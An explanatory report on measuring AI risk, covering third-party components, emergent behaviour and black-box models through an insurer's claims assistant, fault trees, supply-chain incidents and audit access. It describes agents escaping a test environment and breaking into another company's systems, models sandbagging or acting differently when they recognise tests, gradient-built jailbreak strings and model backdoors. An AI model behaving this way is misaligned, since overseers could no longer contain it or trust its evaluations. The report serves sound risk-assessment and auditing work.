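# Measuring AI risk when parts come from third parties, behaviour is emergent and models are black boxes

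## What measuring AI risk means and why it is hard

Measuring AI risk means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause a particular harm and how bad that harm would be. Developers, the organisations that train or adapt AI models, do this before they release a model. Deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use, do it, or should, before customers use the system. Governments increasingly call for it too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments from the Seoul AI safety summit all recommend risk assessments for the most advanced systems but largely leave the method open. The code of practice under the EU act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts disagree on what the state of the art is.

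AI risk is hard to measure partly because the methods that work for bridges and reactors are difficult to apply to AI systems. Developers get many of a system's parts from other organisations and may not foresee everything the system does. Its inner workings are also unreadable, closed to inspection, or both.

### Risk and the figures that resemble it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide, in January 2023. Its part on measurement, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a combination of "an event's probability of occurring and the magnitude or degree of the consequences". NIST includes good consequences as well as bad ones, but only the bad ones matter here, so risk means the probability of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences.

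An imaginary health insurer lets customers type questions about their claims into an AI assistant. A large language model writes the answers. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on its developer's computers and the insurer sends it text over the internet. A smaller model, a classifier, sorts incoming requests by type. The insurer downloaded the classifier from a public site and hired a contractor to fine-tune it, or train it further for this particular job. A document search fetches policy terms and claim files, and a payment tool issues reimbursements. Two safety filters, bought from outside vendors, check each answer before the customer sees it. The assistant handles one million requests a month. The insurer wants to measure the risk that the assistant will show one customer's records to another.

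The insurer might see several figures described as measures of risk. Suppose the hosted model scores 94% on a medical billing exam. That is a capability score, which measures what the model can do. A model that is excellent at billing codes may or may not handle other people's files carefully. Now suppose the insurer tests the assistant with 2,000 questions designed to draw out someone else's records, and it handles 1,990 of them properly. This benchmark result, 99.5%, is more relevant to the risk, but it covers only those 2,000 questions, and customers will type different ones.

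A failure rate comes closer to measuring risk. If the assistant in daily use discloses a wrong record once in 100,000 requests, a million requests a month will produce about ten disclosures. But a statement of risk also needs severity, which the rate leaves out. One of the ten disclosures might reveal the date of a dental check-up, and another a psychiatric diagnosis with a home address.

It is safer to report probability and severity side by side than to report only their product, the expected harm. The product is fine for many purposes, but it hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones. Ten disclosures a month of one record each average ten records a month, and so does a breach of 10,000 records that happens once in a thousand months. An insurer could absorb the small disclosures but might not survive the breach.

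All of these figures also depend on whether a model or a system is being tested. A model is the trained component alone, which takes in text and returns text, while a system is the model plus everything around it. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes an AI system by what it produces, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Jackson and colleagues likewise study the whole system, including its tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that feeds the model and acts on its output).

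The difference is large in the insurer's case. Unless its developer trained it on the insurer's files, the hosted model contains no claim records, so a test of the model alone cannot produce the harm. The harm becomes possible once the insurer connects the document search, and the filters then make it rarer. A risk figure for the model alone therefore matches the assistant's risk only by chance.

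### NIST's list of measurement challenges

NIST gives seven reasons why AI risk is hard to measure. Three correspond to the obstacles above: third-party software, hardware and data; emergent risks that organisations have to track; and inscrutability. The other four would make measurement hard even for a company that had built its whole system and understood it.

There is no consensus on reliable metrics. Measures can be too simple, people can game them, and they can miss differences between the groups that a system affects. If the insurer counts the answers that its filters block, for instance, a rise could result from better filters or from a worse document search. A measurement early in a system's life may give a different result from a later one, and some risks have no effect at first but grow as the system changes. Laboratory results may not match those in real use. A system that takes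 over human work also needs a human baseline for comparison. Call-centre staff sometimes open the wrong file too, and if the insurer never counted how often, it cannot tell whether the assistant makes that mistake more or less often than they did.

Before the list, NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. A blank cell in a spreadsheet adds up as zero, so an unmeasured hazard tends to drop out of the total. Filling the cell with the worst imaginable figure is no better founded. In the *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out what organisations should do, NIST says they should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, so that the gap stays visible to whoever makes the decision. That decision is separate from the measurement, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

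NIST is now revising the framework, though version 1.0, from 2023, remains the latest finished text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, none of which appears in the list of measurement challenges. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.) The diagram published with the announcement keeps the four functions of version 1.0: govern, map, measure and manage.

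### Third parties, emergent behaviour and black boxes

A third-party component of an AI system is a model, dataset, tool, software package or service that the deployer did not make. NIST says the risk can come from the component itself or from how the deployer uses it, and that the developer and deployer may measure risk differently. The developer may not disclose how it measured risk. For example, one of the insurer's filter vendors might advertise a 99% catch rate for personal data. If the vendor tested on card numbers and telephone numbers, that figure may be accurate but of almost no use for predicting how the filter will perform on claim files. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the full text of the framework, adds that bought-in technology may be complex or opaque, and that a supplier's tolerance for risk may differ from the buyer's.

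Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody foresaw from the design or from tests of the parts. There are two kinds. The first arises from training and scale, when a very large model trained on a great deal of text develops abilities or habits that no one intended. NIST is referring to this kind when it lists the difficulty of predicting failure modes "for emergent properties of large-scale pre-trained models" among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. For example, the insurer's hosted model might be able to identify a patient from a file with the name removed. Filters that look for names would then let the answer through.

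Other emergent behaviour arises when parts that each work as intended interact to produce something unintended. NIST notes that risks can come from the interplay of technical and social factors, including a system's interactions with other AI systems. Suppose the insurer's document search returns the closest match when a customer mistypes a policy number, and the language model uses whatever documents it receives. Each part passes its own tests, but together they answer the customer's question from another customer's file. This problem exists only in the assembled assistant, whereas an evaluator could find the re-identification ability by studying the hosted model alone.

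NIST's phrase "emergent risks" is wider than either sense. The framework pairs it with "existing" risks, so it roughly means newly arising risks. If criminals began posing as customers to try to obtain medical records, that would be an emergent risk for the insurer even if every part of the assistant behaved as its developers expected.

"Black box" also has two meanings: a model can be unreadable by nature, or its supplier can choose to keep it closed. The insurer has the downloaded classifier's parameters on its own disk and can print every one of them, but cannot tell from them why the classifier sorted a given request as it did. The developer of the hosted model lets customers only send inputs and see outputs, which is called black-box access. The hosted model is a black box in both senses, and the downloaded classifier only in the first. NIST makes much the same distinction in its entry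 on inscrutability, which lists limited explainability and interpretability as one cause and a lack of transparency or documentation as another. It also lists the inherent uncertainties in AI systems. A contract or a law can open a closed model, at whatever level of access the parties agree on, but cannot make the model's parameters interpretable.

### How nuclear engineers estimated the risk of a meltdown

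Other dangerous industries have also had to quantify accident risk, and the classic example comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, assessed the accident risks of American commercial nuclear power plants. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that examines both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences.

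The directors of the Reactor Safety Study could count broken components but not meltdowns, because a meltdown was an accident "that had never happened before", as an NRC history of the work puts it. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts how Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, proposed to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up, using more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data.

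Two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees, organise the calculation. A fault tree, as Jackson and colleagues explain, starts from an unwanted "top event" and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures where any one is enough. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a pipe break that drains the reactor's coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, develops event trees for loss-of-coolant accidents.

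Some round figures, invented for the purpose, show how the diagrams fit together. Say a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which is sufficient, and each fails to start one time in 100. Both draw on one power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling is lost if pump A and pump B both fail, or if the power fails. For independent failures an AND gate multiplies probabilities, and for rare failures an OR gate very nearly adds them:

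P(no emergency cooling) ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

Nearly all of this comes from the power supply. The second pump looks like strong protection, but the two pumps share a weakness, and the fault tree brings it to light. The fault tree's result then becomes one branch of the event tree. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the containment building leaks in one out of ten cases in which cooling fails, the event tree has these endings:

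| Emergency cooling | Containment | Frequency per reactor-year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | About 1 in 1,000 | Repairs |
| Fails | Holds | About 1 in 1 million | Ruined reactor |
| Fails | Leaks | About 1 in 9 million | Radioactive release |

Each row pairs a probability with a severity, as the definition of risk requires. Calculating the frequency of a release did not require observing one.

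The calculation needs three kinds of knowledge. The first is a failure rate for every component. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* has one appendix of failure data and another on common-mode failures, in which several components fail for a shared reason. The second is a list of the ways things can go wrong, because a failure missing from the tree adds nothing to the total. The third is an understanding of the mechanism, so that the engineer knows which failures combine to produce which outcome.

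Even for reactors, limited data made the calculations uncertain, according to the NRC, yet the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Critics attacked the numbers so vigorously that the commission set up an outside review in 1977.

### Where the method breaks down for AI

Jackson and colleagues conclude that classical probabilistic risk assessment fits AI poorly without significant adaptation. That method relies on engineers identifying most failure modes in advance. This is hard with a language model because it works in open-ended settings, its decision logic is opaque, and its failures can be hard to notice, as when an assistant quotes the wrong customer's file in its usual fluent prose. Researchers have begun to build risk models specifically for AI.

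The insurer could still draw a fault tree for its assistant. Suppose the document search returns another customer's file in one request out of 1,000. The hosted model uses that file in its draft answer one time in ten, and each of the two filters misses such a draft one time in ten. A disclosure requires all four failures, so the probability is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a million. At a million requests a month, the insurer should expect about one disclosure a month.

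Third-party components make the failure rates in this calculation less reliable. The insurer took the filters' miss rates from the vendors, who tested the filters on their own data, using their own definition of a miss. If each filter misses three claim-file disclosures in ten, the expected number rises from one a month to nine.

Emergent behaviour makes the list of failure modes unreliable. The insurer's tree includes only one route to a disclosure, through the document search. There may be another, in which the classifier mislabels an unusual request and the payment tool replies with a confirmation that names a different patient. If that happened 20 times a month, the true total would be 21 disclosures a month, but the estimate from the tree would still be one. Measuring the four known failures more carefully would not correct this error.

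Black-box models make the mechanism harder to understand. (They also make failure rates harder to obtain, since a supplier that keeps its model closed may also withhold its test results.) Multiplying the filters' miss rates is correct only if the filters miss drafts independently. If both vendors built their products on the same underlying model, a draft that slips past one filter may always slip past the other. In that case the second filter adds nothing, and the insurer should expect ten disclosures a month. A nuclear engineer can find a shared power supply on a wiring diagram, but the insurer has no such diagram for its filters. Even if it had the parameters of both, it could not simply read off which drafts they would both let through.

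## Listing the parts that others supplied

A fault tree includes only the components its author knows about, so measurement begins with an inventory. The insurer lists every part of the claims assistant that can affect an answer, and records each part's supplier, its version and whatever the insurer could not find out about it.

### Taking the inventory

Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, propose a scheme for organisations with little AI expertise. They sort the parts of an AI system into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and ask who created, hosts, set up and uses each part. A company may fill several of these roles or share one with other companies. The answers give the organisation a list of people to ask about risk.

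Sheh and Geappen count as data everything that contributes to the output, including training data and documents that the system looks up while it runs. The insurer's own claim files therefore belong on the list.

Parts that rarely run also belong on the list. Sheh and Geappen imagine a hospital that buys a chatbot to advise its doctors. The chatbot normally uses a specialised medical model, but silently switches to a general one when that model is unavailable. If the hospital lists only the medical model, it won't test the general one. Once it knows about both, it can forbid the silent switch or require the chatbot to tell doctors when it is running without the medical model.

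The claims assistant also has parts that a short description would leave out. Suppose the contractor who fine-tuned the classifier delivered an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that loads on top of the original model. The document search needs an embedding model and an index. The embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings, and the index stores those numbers. Ordinary software packages connect all the parts.

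| Part | Supplier | What the insurer can record | What it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Its developer | Name, version label, contract terms | Training data, size, changes behind the label |
| Downloaded classifier | Whoever uploaded it | The exact file, any accompanying notes | Whether the notes are true, which models it derives from |
| Adapter | Contractor | The exact file, the contractor's account of the training | Whether the contractor used only the agreed data |
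| Document search | Open-source project, plus the insurer's own files | Embedding model, date of the index | What the embedding model learned from |
| Payment tool | Payments company | The requests it accepts | The software behind it |
| Two safety filters | Two vendors | Product versions, advertised catch rates | Test data, underlying models |
| Software packages | Thousands of companies and volunteers | Names, versions | Packages that run on suppliers' computers |
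| Hosting | Cloud company | Location, service terms | Most changes to hardware and drivers |

The last column matters most for measuring risk. It helps to note why each answer is missing. A filter vendor might name its underlying model under a confidentiality agreement if the insurer asked. The person who uploaded the classifier may have kept no record of its training data, in which case the insurer has to rely on tests.

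### The size of the software supply chain

The row for software packages would be far longer than the rest of the table if it were written out in full. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how long such a list can get. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for each job in building and running an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. Then they traced each project's dependencies, the other packages it needs to work.

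The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Only 82.6 million of those lines are in the projects that an operator chooses, and the dependencies that come with them contain nearly four times as many.

The insurer's own list would be shorter, because the stack includes software for training large models, and the insurer leaves that training to its suppliers. But the count is too low in other respects, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace indirect dependencies for components written in C and C++, and could not include software that a program calls only while running, such as graphics-chip drivers. Much of the code may never run in a given system, so the count does not measure danger, but it does show that there is too much code for the insurer's staff to read in full.

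### Parts that nobody can read

An engineer could at least read any one of those packages. Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, configuration files and prompt templates, from trained artifacts, such as models, adapters and quantised copies (models whose parameters are stored at lower precision to make them cheaper to run). People can tell what a symbolic artifact does by reading it, but inspection alone is not enough for a trained artifact. If the payments company sends a new version of a script, the insurer's engineers can compare it with the old one line by line. If they compared two versions of the classifier, they would find millions of changed numbers.

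Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the usual ways of controlling software fail for AI systems in four respects: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

An artifact is verifiable if an outsider can confirm that it is what its producer claims. For some ordinary software, the outsider can rebuild the program from source code and compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. This does not work for training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different parameters. The insurer can use a hash to check that it has the file the contractor sent, but not that the contractor trained the adapter on the agreed data or that the adapter is free of backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger).

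Versioning means being able to restore a combination of parts known to work. Software engineers do this with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package. But an adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained on, and an index only with the embedding model that produced it. No package manager enforces either rule. If the insurer updated the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the search would still return documents, but they would be less relevant. The hosted model is even harder to version because its developer can replace it and the insurer cannot reinstall the old one.

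Observability means being able to notice a change in behaviour and attribute it to a part. Ordinary software often fails with an error message, whereas a failing AI system may keep giving plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a document-search system whose answers get worse over two weeks as its operators rebuild the index, tighten a filter and edit the instructions to the model. Response times stay normal. Without a record of which versions produced each answer, the operators cannot tell which change caused the decline. The insurer could log the versions of its own parts with every answer, but it would need the hosted model's developer to supply the rest.

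Traceability means being able to list everything that went into an artifact and everything later made from it. This is difficult because a model can derive from several others. Developers train some models to imitate a larger one, and make others by averaging the parameters of several existing models. The sites that distribute models record these relationships only partially.

### The LiteLLM compromise

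Two incidents show how far an inventory helps. The first involved LiteLLM, an open-source package that gives applications a common way to call language models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it containing code that stole passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company believes the attack originated in Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. Early evidence suggested the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's published source code did not contain the malicious code.

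Many of the people at risk had not chosen to use LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. Someone who installed one of those packages that morning could receive the malware without knowing that LiteLLM was involved. Installing the second malicious version, 1.82.8, was enough to run the malware.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the best available because it runs the registry. However, the number of downloads is not the number of victims, since automated systems download packages repeatedly.

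With a complete list of installed packages, the insurer could search for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 without having to settle which account is right. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a public advisory, gives the affected versions in a form that software can match against such a list. Without the list, engineers would have to search every machine while the thieves could use the stolen credentials.

The insurer could not have used the list to spot the problem beforehand, because nothing in the entry "LiteLLM 1.82.8" shows that it is riskier than "LiteLLM 1.82.6". Trivy would probably not have been listed, because LiteLLM used it to check releases and did not ship it to customers. The list also omits software that suppliers run on their own servers. If a filter vendor had installed the bad version there, the attackers might have reached claim data on those servers.

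A lock file made before the attack would have prevented the installation, because it restricts the installer to the versions in the inventory. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. It recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release, except for urgent security fixes.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

The second incident involved LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

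An inventory entry reading "LAION-5B" would not have revealed this, nor would a spot check. The identified images make up about one in five million of the dataset, so a reviewer checking 100,000 random images would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

The entry would have become valuable after the discovery. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. But nobody could list those models, because no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it, or those models to other people's adapted versions. A company using an image generator three steps down the chain would have needed every earlier developer to record its sources and pass the record on.

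A company that found LAION-5B in its model's ancestry would still not know how the images had affected the model. The repair would also be harder than it was for LiteLLM's users, who could replace the bad package the same day, though they also had to change every password it might have stolen. Removing data from a model's history generally means training a new model.

### Bills of materials, model cards and transparency scores

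Suppliers know much that the insurer cannot find out, and standard formats exist for recording it. A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's components. The two main formats for software are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. Sheh and Geappen explain that both now have fields for AI models, covering training datasets, provenance, licences and integrity. Model cards, which are short documents that developers publish with their models, focus instead on performance and intended use. Sheh and Geappen compare model cards to the nutrition label on food, and bills of materials to the list of ingredients.

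The list of parts could be more useful to the insurer than the performance figures, because it could show whether the insurer's two filters share an underlying model. Finding two different models would be reassuring but not conclusive, since models trained on similar data can miss the same cases.

The formats are only useful if suppliers fill them in. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that developers have commercial and legal reasons not to: a data licence may forbid disclosure, the training method may be a trade secret, and disclosure may increase liability. They add that bills of materials and model cards describe each artifact separately, without linking them into the kind of lineage record that was needed in the LAION-5B case.

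An annual index measures how much developers disclose voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which records whether the company discloses a particular piece of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may be due to stricter scoring, since the team changed the indicators in 2025 and raised the standard for several of them (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* web page, 2025).

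The companies were especially secretive about training data. Six, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. Companies that release their models' parameters were not always open about other things. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release theirs, and they scored 32 and 26. IBM scored 95, so a large company can evidently disclose most of what the index covers.

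A company could score well by publishing alarming test results, so a high score does not mean that its model is safe. The insurer would learn more from the individual indicators than from the total. One indicator covers whether a developer reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses, and Wan and colleagues found that no company reported this adequately. A model trained on the test questions may do better on them than on questions from the insurer's customers.

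### What EU law requires developers to pass on

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to provide documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. General-purpose models include large language models like the insurer's hosted one. Under the act, such a company is a downstream provider, and the insurer would be one because it assembled the assistant. The documentation must enable the company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

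These items would fill several gaps in the insurer's table, but the Annex XII list does not include the results of risk tests. Developers of the most capable models must document their evaluations for regulators, though the act does not give their customers a right to see them. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and it exempts most open-source models from the duty to inform customers. The article probably does not cover the downloaded classifier, since a model that only sorts requests is unlikely to count as general-purpose.

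The duties to inform have applied since 2 August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The amendment did not suspend or defer the existing duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026).

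Those rules matter here because Article 25, in its 2024 form, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that parliamentary officials negotiating the amendment provisionally agreed to extend such cooperation duties to general-purpose model developers and to make breaches punishable. A company that wants to rely on Article 25 should therefore read the amended text rather than the 2024 one. The insurer probably cannot rely on it, because its system answers questions about claims, while Annex III of the 2024 act covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for health insurance. The insurer would have to obtain the same information by contract.

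### Why a developer's risk figure may not fit

Even a developer that discloses everything reports results from its own tests. It may have tested the model with safeguards that the deployer does not receive, or at full precision when the deployer runs a quantised copy. Conversely, a figure for the bare model may overstate the risk of a product with filters. The developer may also define failure differently from the deployer.

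The mix of test cases can mislead just as badly. The insurer's fault tree included a one-in-ten chance that the hosted model would use a wrong file in its draft. Suppose that figure came from the developer, who gave the model documents that did not match the question and counted how often it used them anyway. In 90% of the tests the document was about an obviously different subject, and the model used it 5% of the time. In the other 10% the document closely resembled the right one, and the model used it 55% of the time:

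(0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.55) = 0.10

At the insurer, the wrong document is usually another customer's claim file, with the same layout and much the same wording. If close resemblances make up 90% of its cases, the calculation becomes:

(0.1 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.55) = 0.50

The expected number of disclosures rises from one a month to five, even though the developer's figure was accurate and the model has not changed. The insurer can make this correction only if the developer publishes the two rates separately. The insurer should therefore ask for results by type of case. Next to each figure in the inventory, it should record which version the supplier tested, which safeguards were in place, and what the supplier counted as a failure.

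## Deciding what access to the model is needed

Access to a model determines which tests an evaluator can run, and therefore which claims about risk the results can support. The insurer has black-box access to its hosted model, meaning it can only send text and read the replies, but it can inspect the internals of the downloaded classifier and train it further.

### Five levels of access

An audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, often by people outside the company that built it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the testing methods that each level of access makes possible.

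Black-box access is enough to run a set of test questions, or to keep rewording a question until the model fails. The results support claims about how often the model fails on inputs like those tested. They can show that a failure exists, but they can't prove that the model has none, however many questions it answers well.

Some developers also supply output probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. Suppose the hosted model addresses a reply to the right customer, but the probabilities show that it had a 3% chance of writing another customer's name. An auditor who saw only the replies would have to repeat the question about 33 times to expect to see that name once. An auditor with the probabilities can therefore make claims about near misses as well as failures.

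Permission to fine-tune a model lets an auditor support claims about what the model is able to do, even if it doesn't do it when asked. Developers train models to withhold harmful abilities, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of examples brought those abilities back. Suppose the hosted model is correct only 5% of the time when an auditor asks it to identify patients from files with the names removed. If the auditor trained it on 50 solved examples and it then got 60% of new files right, that would suggest it already had the ability, since 50 examples are probably too few to teach it.

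White-box access lets an auditor examine and change a model's weights and internal activity. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer of calculations to the next. An auditor can read these numbers for signs of what the model is computing, or change them and observe the effect. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to construct inputs that make the model fail. These methods support claims about worst-case behaviour and the causes of a failure.

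Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents and other background, such as training data, code and internal test results, and for help from the developer's staff. This material can support a claim that the developer tested the model without filters, or never trained it on medical records, but it cannot show how the model behaves. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee access to this material. The insurer, for example, has complete white-box access to its classifier but almost no documents about it.

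The terms of access affect what a reader can conclude from an audit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

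### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and they naturally choose those that seem relevant. Inputs that no person would think of can also cause failures. Software with access to a model's gradients can construct strings of apparent gibberish that make a language model ignore its safety training. Strings built on open-weight models have also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor can therefore attack a closed model this way, but only with white-box access to a different model.

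Black-box access also prevents an auditor from testing parts separately. If the hosted model's developer runs its own filter on the service, the insurer sees only the combined result. A low failure rate might mean that the model rarely fails, or that a strict filter catches most of its failures, in which case the system would become dangerous if the developer relaxed the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answers.

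White-box methods can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which black-box testing does poorly. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its users' opinions. To rule out that a model tailors its answers to each user's politics, an auditor testing outputs can only collect examples in which it did not. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would lack the information it needs to tailor its answers. This inference holds only if the classifier would have found that information had it been there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

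Developers worry that deeper access would leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the parameters. Auditors could also work on site, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that an audit needs at least black-box access to the trained model. Training data, training methods and architecture can all suggest problems, but two models that share any one of them may behave differently, so an auditor has to test the trained model to learn how it behaves. Cen and Alur compare this testing to crash-testing a car. Access to the weights would be like inspecting every component too.

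They add that black-box tests reveal little about a company's technology and let auditors try situations that have not yet arisen. The tests are also cheap enough to repeat often, and they still work after the developer changes the model's architecture. These last two advantages matter a great deal to the insurer, because its hosted model can change without notice, and a detailed study of the old version's activations might not apply to the new one.

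Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a default assumption. A developer benefits from disclosing little if its system is assumed to comply with the rules, because weak evidence won't overturn that assumption, but has a reason to give auditors more access if the system is assumed not to comply. The insurer could assume non-compliance when it chooses suppliers, although a small customer may have little influence over a large developer.

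The two papers disagree over how far to trust a model's outputs, though neither claims that outputs are useless or that they are always enough. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That is too strong, because it holds only if the developer passes on the model's real outputs and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

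### What more access buys

Cen later tested, with Goyal and Ho, what happens when a developer doesn't pass on the real outputs. For their November 2026 paper, they simulated three kinds of audit. In each one they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and the probe's size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

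One audit of 1,650 small classifiers estimated each model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, whereas more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from average outputs, and averages can be estimated more accurately with more outputs.

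In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how well it separated manipulated responses from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With access only to the models' yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the raw scores behind the predictions added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers added about 0.11 more, so the average with full access was still only about 0.7.

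The last audit tried to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The test lies came from models instructed to deceive. Access to activations from the layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data helped but did not fully replace access. On average, a probe without activations scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations, while a probe with one layer scored 0.92 after training on only 100.

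With full access and all the data, the probes' scores averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. When a model lied by changing its choice of answer under situational pressure, two of the probes did no better than chance. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the training lies. An auditor who has access to the activations and reports "99% accurate lie detection" could therefore mislead a customer as badly as a vendor that tests its filter on card numbers.

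The three audits were simulations, two of them on tiny models, and better probes might get more from the same access. Still, the results suggest that whether black-box access is enough depends on what the insurer wants to know. The rate at which the hosted model uses a wrong file is much like a fairness gap, so the insurer would do better to pay for more queries than to spend a year negotiating for the weights. More queries would help much less if the insurer wanted to know whether the model, or its developer, was concealing something.

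### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It might act more carefully than usual. It might also deliberately score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging and which could hide a dangerous ability.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter to the insurer. Suppose the hosted model uses a wrong file 10% of the time in ordinary work but never does so when it recognises a test, and suppose it recognises 96% of the tests. The measured rate would be:

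(0.96 × 0) + (0.04 × 0.10) = 0.004

The fault tree would then predict one disclosure every 25 months instead of one a month. But if the model made the mistake equally often whether or not it recognised the test, the measured rate would be 10%, and its awareness would not distort the result. The size of the measurement error depends on the share of tests the model recognises and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

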